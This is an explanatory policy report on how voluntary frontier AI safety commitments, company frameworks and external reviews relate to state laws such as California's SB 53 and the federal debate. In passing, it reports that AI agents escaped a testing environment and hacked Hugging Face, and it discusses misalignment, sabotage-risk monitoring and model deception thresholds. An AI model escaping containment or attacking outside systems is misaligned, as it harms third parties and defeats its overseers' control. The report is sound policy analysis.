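The July 2023 version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A company whose next model was weaker than GPT-4 would have promised nothing about it. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not undo the commitments.

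Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded a consortium called the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as implementing a frontier AI framework, partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by 7 February 2025, a few days before a follow-up summit in Paris. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats the White House list almost item by item and adds a promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Each framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model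 or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

The promise not to deploy is strong, but each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others. The Seoul text also lets companies change the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" if they explain the change publicly. That promise is in paragraph IV, so a company that dropped it could argue that the text allowed this.

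### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

Jennifer Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 companies on information published by the companies by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time and settled disagreements with their co-authors.

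The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A company got a point only if the researchers found documents in which it showed that it had done what the indicator described. Missing evidence counted as zero because the researchers could not tell whether a company had done nothing or had done the work without disclosing it. They thought it fair to expect disclosure because the companies had made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency, though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything.

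A company that protects its weights with excellent cybersecurity, watches for disloyal employees and lets only a few people access the files would still score zero out of three if it kept all this secret to avoid helping thieves. A company with no protection at all would get the same score. The 17% average therefore shows that companies told the public very little about how they protect their weights, but it doesn't measure how secure the weights were.

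Other scoring choices raised the scores. A company with no image or audio models automatically passed the indicators on labelling images and audio, which helped push the average for that commitment to 92%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even if the company did other things that worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

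Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. The eight companies that make image or audio models averaged 84% on labelling, the highest figure for any commitment. Labels need a shared format, and six of the eight helped run the coalition behind the main one. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

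### Did joining the Frontier Model Forum make a difference?

The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, and companies that signed in July 2023 did better on average than those that signed later. These two patterns are mostly the same pattern, because six of the seven earliest signatories belonged to the Forum:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023, in the Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 74% |
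| Signed July 2023, not in the Forum | Inflection | 37% |
| Signed September 2023, not in the Forum | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% |
| Signed July 2024, not in the Forum | Apple | 13% |

Inflection was among the first companies to sign, but it scored below the average for the September group. One company is weak evidence, but its score is a reason to doubt that signing early made much difference.

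Forum membership may not have made much difference either. The members build some of the world's most capable models, so they had more safety work to describe and more staff to describe it. The White House also wrote the commitments with companies like them in mind. A company that mostly builds on other firms' models has few model weights of its own to protect, so it has little to report about protecting them. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first signatories' businesses already fitted the commitments better.

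The Forum's four founders started it the month they signed the commitments, so nobody can compare their record as signatories before and after they joined. Amazon and Meta would make a better test because they joined ten months after signing. Suppose their average score rose from 50% just before they joined to 67% at the end of 2024, while the average for similar companies outside the Forum rose from 40% to 52%. The members would have gained 17 points and the outsiders 12, so membership might account for about five points of the members' gain. Nobody appears to have scored the companies in early 2024, but a researcher could try to reconstruct the scores from archived web pages.

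### Who published a frontier AI framework?

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks, and twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In comparison, all twenty carmakers that signed the 2016 braking pledge eventually met its main target, although they had more than six years to do so.

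Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical guide to all three. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. The other six companies with frameworks are Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The six include all three Chinese signatories. IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM summarised how it already governed AI but published no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

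The thresholds in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. For example, a developer might decide to test whether each new model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that can until filters reliably block such requests. Anthropic also has a threshold for models that can automate AI research, since such models could speed up the development of more dangerous ones.

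Companies were slower to keep an earlier promise about testing. At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the government's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. When the magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, officials said the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

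### How the promises changed by late 2026

The AI Downside points out that OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it weaken its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. Such a clause protects a careful company from losing customers to a reckless one, but it makes everyone's safeguards depend on the least careful competitor. If five companies all require the same safeguard, and each may drop it once another has released a model without it, the first such release allows the other four to drop it too.

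Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are low enough. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed this change among his complaints about Anthropic in October 2026. He also objected to a second, weaker document, the "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally.

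Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed both changes for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can do much more to raise industry standards if it stays at the frontier. On that view, if Anthropic stopped alone, it would lose the influence that makes its caution useful. This is a reasonable argument against unilateral promises in general, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it made such a promise, and in 2024, when it signed the Seoul text.

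*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, 2026) describes a wider review, which similarly found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

Over the same period, some companies disclosed more to outsiders. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions, together with an independent review by METR. Anthropic was not yet obliged to do this, and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described it as "practice" for duties that the company's own policy might later impose. Anthropic then published full risk reports in February and August 2026. In early 2026 Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot exercise in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies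 use internally (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It calls for stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee at each company to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

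Wang and colleagues had found that the 2023 commitments created no way to monitor what companies did, a flaw the audits partly address. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) sees the agreement as a path towards self-regulation and a mostly positive step, though it leaves questions open.

The companies signed after a series of AI cybersecurity incidents. One was a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. The pre-emption model predicts this sequence, since firms should offer more when an accident makes regulation more likely. But some of the ideas predated the incidents. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test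 advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers.

### METR checks Anthropic's claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles the safety cases that regulators want from makers of driverless cars. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that it would probably catch or contain much of the misalignment it doesn't know about.

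Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons also got worse, because the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. The gap had lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. Someone who compared the company's published policy with the Seoul text during those months could not have found the problem.

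On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

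Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. If the risk was low because the models weren't capable of great harm, the risk will rise as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, Anthropic could have blocked a harsher review, and the public might never have learned about it.

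METR had much more access for two documents that it published on 5 November. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, but METR's specialists could say only that a breach was plausible, even with extensive private data. Anthropic had also revised this threshold since its February report, which makes it harder to track the company's progress towards it.

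The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, since publishing such information could itself increase the risk. But because readers can't check the redacted evidence themselves, they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

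Such reviews can at least change what a company writes. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned revisions, and METR updated its review to account for them.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, but the top two are not yet feasible. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. METR's November review appeared 16 weeks after the date its conclusions applied to.

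### What would the companies have done anyway?

Some of this activity would almost certainly have happened without any pledge, because a company that sells access to a model has to explain what the model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI also published frameworks before anyone signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments can't have caused those. The frameworks probably influenced the commitments, in which the two governments asked other companies for a kind of document that the leading developers had already written.

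The Seoul commitments are more likely to have influenced the companies that published frameworks afterwards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the month of the deadline, much as General Motors and three other carmakers finished fitting automatic brakes just in time for their own deadline. All twelve frameworks on METR's list belong to signatories, but this is weaker evidence because a company that already planned to write a framework had little reason not to sign, and METR organised its list around the commitments. It will be harder to tell whether the commitments influenced later frameworks, since some laws now require developers to publish them.

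The most useful evidence that a company follows its framework would be a case in which complying with a threshold cost it money. Amodei has listed steps Anthropic took for safety at a commercial cost, including delaying its Mythos model and adding strong safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

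*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. A wave of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved came first, and is a likelier cause than a pledge from 2024. Cotra argues that talk of audits is premature in one respect, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove.

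Company records could settle some of this. An auditor could ask a developer which models since 2023 came close to one of its thresholds and, for each one, what the safety staff recommended, what the company decided and when it had originally planned the release. Drafts and budgets from before the company signed the pledge would show whether it was already planning the same tests. Records from a similar developer that never signed would help separate the effect of the pledge from pressures on the whole industry. If no threshold had ever delayed a release, the safety staff's recommendations would help the auditor tell whether the models were all safe enough or the company had set its thresholds too high to matter.

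## How did the frontier AI commitments become law, and what was left out?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for assessing and limiting severe risks. By July 2026 the European Union and three American states had made such frameworks part of their rules. But the states left out the companies' strongest promise, which was not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

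The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which requires signatories to have a written safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance in some other way, according to METR. Similarly, the FAA accepts some aviation standards as one means of compliance.

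In the United States, California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three laws use "the same core regulatory template".

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
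| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^25 operations, with exceptions | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Company size | Any | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for most duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | Same as California | Same as California |
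| Framework | Goes to the EU's AI Office | Public | Public, in more detail | Public |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any | Yearly audit |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the AI Act | $1 million per violation | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
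| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois fines.

### How a company's own framework becomes binding

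SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own safety policy. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, works as follows:

1. A company checks whether the main duties apply to it. They do if it has trained a model above the computing threshold, or started to, and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.
2. The company writes a framework on ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it protects model weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
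3. The company publishes the framework on its website. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and keep the full text for five years.
4. The company has to follow the framework. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out.
5. The company reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
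6. If the company breaks the framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Nobody else can sue for this penalty.

The second step gives companies a lot of freedom. They have to describe their approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could comply with a weak framework as long as it covered all ten subjects and the company followed it.

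SB 53 also goes beyond the framework. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, though the public cannot see the summaries.

### Does SB 53 reward vague promises?

Suppose two companies test whether their new models help someone make a biological weapon. In its framework, Company A promises to hold back any model that gives useful help in more than 1% of tests, while Company B promises "appropriate safeguards". A's model helps in 8 of 500 tests (1.6%), and B's helps in 40 of 500 (8%). Both companies release their models. A has clearly broken its framework and could be fined. To fine B, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that its safeguards were not appropriate.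 B therefore faces less legal risk even though its model is more dangerous, which gives A a good reason to make its next framework vaguer.

A few weeks after SB 53, California's AI safety law, took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It believed this one could not, though it had no definitive test and relied on substitutes. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that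 it was investigating.

Companies can also separate what they promise the public from what they promise the state. Anthropic, for example, keeps its "frontier compliance framework" separate from its main safety policy. A company that may have to pay for breaking promises in its compliance framework has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in another document.

California's $1 million fine is small for a large company. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million. California could seek several fines for several violations, and a court's finding that a company broke its safety policy might drive customers away. But the fine alone would probably not persuade a company to delay a profitable release.

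*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the flexible approach. Lawmakers risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. The paper argues that SB 53 eases this problem by letting the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards while government collects evidence for later rules. It also argues that the law isn't sufficient and that California should build up its ability to check what companies report. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the working group behind the law and has since joined Anthropic, so the paper is partly a defence of its authors' own approach.

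The Codex dispute somewhat supports their argument. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had published a framework, and OpenAI then had to explain publicly how it interpreted its own wording. But if companies respond by writing vaguer frameworks, they will produce less of the evidence the law is meant to collect. New York's requirement for more detailed frameworks may limit this problem, depending on how strictly the state interprets it.

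### What do nine frameworks have in common?

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine texts as they stood in June 2026. Six were state bills: the three that became law, a California bill Newsom vetoed, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three were the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators.

All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. Developers can publish a redacted version or a summary of the framework. The EU Code is particularly lenient about publication, requiring a public summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

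The four shared duties are modest because they had to appear in all nine texts, including the two that CSIS considers the lightest, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. Protection of model weights, for example, is excluded because it appears in every text except Anthropic's. This overlap shows that lawmakers adopted the companies' basic approach, but not that they considered it sufficient.

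CSIS also found that the strictest state bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. The pattern is real but rests on a small sample. Of the six bills, only California's, which was vetoed, had definitely failed, and much of the other evidence comes from provisions that legislators removed before a bill passed. Illinois passed a stricter law than California's, and Michigan's bill, which also requires outside audits, is still pending.

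The texts are similar partly because the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, campaigned for the California bill that Newsom vetoed and then led a working group on the EU Code. Another leader of a Code working group helped write California's report on frontier AI. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on texts in both California and the EU. CSIS therefore doubts that the EU simply exported its rules to the United States.

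### What lawmakers left out

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt to regulate frontier AI in California. Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required companies that rent out computing clusters to check whether customers were training covered models.

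California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes what SB 1047 contained and how legislators later narrowed its successor:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 before its final amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test | Model cost over $100 million to train | Company revenue over $100 million | Company revenue over $500 million |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required | Not required |
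| Outside audit | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Who could update the law's scope | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, with yearly advice |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

The fines are not directly comparable, because SB 1047's main penalties would have applied when a model caused harm or an imminent danger. But the developer of even the smallest model it covered could have been fined $10 million for a first offence.

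In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security", and that it ignored how people used them. SB 53 doesn't answer the first objection any better, since it also leaves out smaller models and applies most of its duties only to companies above a revenue threshold. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring less of companies, which suggests that the lighter burden mattered more to its success than its coverage did. But Newsom had also asked for rules based on better evidence, and he then appointed the working group whose report shaped SB 53.

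No American state has revived the shutdown requirement. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited releasing high-risk models, which the companies had promised in Seoul not to do, but legislators removed that provision too. SB 53 can still make such a promise binding on a company that puts it in its framework, but the company can later remove the promise as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

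Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. CSIS considers this decision consistent with the Seoul commitments, but notes that no authority could have forced Anthropic to make it.

Newsom's working group proposed outside evaluation in June 2025, and Wiener added it to SB 53 the next month, but legislators removed it that September. New York's bill began with a similar requirement and also lost it. The EU Code kept one, but a company can skip it if a new model is as safe as an existing one or if it can't find a suitable evaluator.

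Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the audit covers only whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework. In the earlier example, an auditor could easily find that Company A broke its promise, but might have little to report about Company B. Audits of procedures in the chemical industry had the same limit.

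SB 53's whistleblower protections also became narrower. They no longer cover contractors and apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the late changes weakened safeguards critics had wanted. Other employees in California have some protection under an older state law, which covers anyone who reports a violation of SB 53 to the government.

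### Did voluntary practice prepare the law or limit it?

The companies' frameworks may have made legislation easier, because they gave lawmakers a working model that the main developers already used. They may also have limited what the law required, because legislators who could copy existing practice had less need to demand anything stricter.

The legislature's findings in SB 53 support the view that voluntary practice prepared the law. Legislators recognised that the major developers had already established the publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice", but found that not all of them reported enough to protect the public and concluded that reporting must be mandatory. This is unusually direct evidence of hardening. It also counts against displacement, since the legislators cited voluntary practice and its shortcomings as reasons for a law.

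The states also added duties that the Seoul commitments lacked. A company must now report certain incidents to the government by a deadline, and in California and Illinois it may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger. California's attorney general can now sue a company that breaks its promises, whereas in 2024 an outsider who found a broken promise could only criticize the company publicly.

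Changes in the bills' texts support the idea of a ceiling. The Assembly committee said that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were among the bill's opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

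California's compromise then appears to have influenced other states, including New York. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The final text came later, with the same thresholds as SB 53 and fewer duties than earlier versions. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which a finished compromise in one state becomes the natural choice for the next. Newsom encouraged this by presenting SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

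Neither the committee's explanation nor the New York amendments show that the voluntary frameworks limited how strict the laws were. Trade associations would probably have opposed audits and large fines even if no company had published a framework. Most likely, companies' existing practice determined what kind of law the states passed, and industry opposition determined how strict it was. The frameworks may still have helped the opponents, since a legislator who gave up an audit requirement could still pass a publication requirement.

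Illinois went further than California, which had dropped mandatory third-party audits less than a year earlier. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, an aggregator's summary, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill while trade groups criticised it. If so, the two leading developers may have wanted their largest rivals to face the same duty, but they can't have expected the audits to hurt small competitors, which the law exempts.

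Supporters hope the state laws will work as a national standard. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer that wants to sell in all three has to meet the strictest version of each duty in at least one of them, and may find it simplest to use one policy nationwide.

### The first hack, and the first lawsuit

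In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. California's SB 53 had required incident reports for more than six months by then, but the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The threshold for a critical safety incident is high. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other incidents count if they cause catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. When legislators narrowed the bill in September 2025, they restricted some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The EU Code, by contrast, requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. After the hack, Wiener said that Newsom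 should have accepted the original bill.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and asked a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up the resulting profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

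According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. The lawsuit relies mainly on older law. The complaint's caption cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53's penalty section. SB 53 could still matter, because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes.

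Bonta's choice suggests that the new law was not well suited to the first major incident after it took effect. By early December, he and a state senator had introduced a bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The bill's timing fits the pre-emption model.

More evidence about enforcement may come soon. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of reported incidents, without naming the companies. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over frontier developers on 2 August 2026, so it has had only four months to use them.

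### The federal push to override the states

The Trump administration wants a single national framework to replace the states' AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on such laws in 2025 but dropped it. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt, in a defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered cumbersome.

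A federal statute could achieve this, and under SB 53's own terms, federal law would prevail over it. Newsom had said he would accept national standards that matched or exceeded SB 53's protections, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025). The states risk having Congress override their laws without matching their protections.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It adopted the main duties in the state laws but would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. If it had taken effect in January 2027, the override would have lasted until January 2030 and could have postponed Illinois's first audits by two years.

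The administration had meanwhile become more concerned about safety. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, one of Trump's economic advisers said the White House was studying an order that would let powerful models reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump issued in June created a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government access to models before release. The federal testing centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

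The voluntary scheme seems to have displaced a requirement, since officials considered one first. But the adviser had said only that they were studying it, and the administration generally opposed new regulation, so it might have rejected a requirement even if no company had been willing to volunteer. The scheme gives the government a chance to find a dangerous ability before release, but companies don't have to wait for permission.

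Three stricter federal proposals were pending on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although one comes from Trahan, who had helped write the draft with the three-year override.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models caused to others. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, though most of its provisions would not take effect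 for 18 months.

If Congress passed any of these proposals, the government would gain the power to stop a release. SB 1047 would have made releases illegal in some cases, while the later state laws left the decision to companies. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

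## Do voluntary standards bind firms when no regulator adopts them?

A company can face consequences for ignoring a safety standard even if no regulator has adopted it, because people it injures can sue. In the United States they often sue for negligence, which requires proving that the company owed them a duty to be careful, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused their injury. Industry standards mostly help courts judge whether a company took reasonable care, since few judges or jurors have designed a car or trained an AI model.

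### How courts treat an industry standard

A court can find a firm at fault even if it does what everyone else in its industry does. In 1932 an American court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver on board, although most tugs did without one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost for lack of it. Suppose a receiver costs $100 a year, and a tug without one has a 1% chance each year of losing a $50,000 cargo in a storm that a radio forecast would have helped it avoid. The expected loss is $500 a year, so a reasonable owner would buy the receiver whatever other owners do.

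Ignoring a written standard is also risky. *Donlon v. Gluck Group*, a 2011 case in New Jersey, concerned stairs that did not meet a voluntary ASTM standard. The court ruled that a jury could conclude from this that the stairs were unsafe, but could also find the standard unpersuasive. *Swords and Shields*, by the law professor Marchant (2025), reviews dozens of cases, including this one. Marchant describes standards as giving some protection to companies that meet them and some support to claims against companies that don't.

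California's Supreme Court applied a similar principle in Toyota's favor in 2018, ruling that a manufacturer can use evidence of industry custom to show that it acted reasonably. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that manufacturers can't defend themselves by citing industry standards in strict liability cases, where the injured person must prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The court reasoned that the standards are evidence about the manufacturer's conduct, while the case is about the product.

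Courts also give more weight to standards from established bodies such as SAE and ISO than to those written by a few companies, so the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practices would probably count for less than an SAE standard. An AI developer's own framework would be even weaker evidence of what the industry considers reasonable, but an injured person's lawyer could use it to show that the developer knew about a danger.

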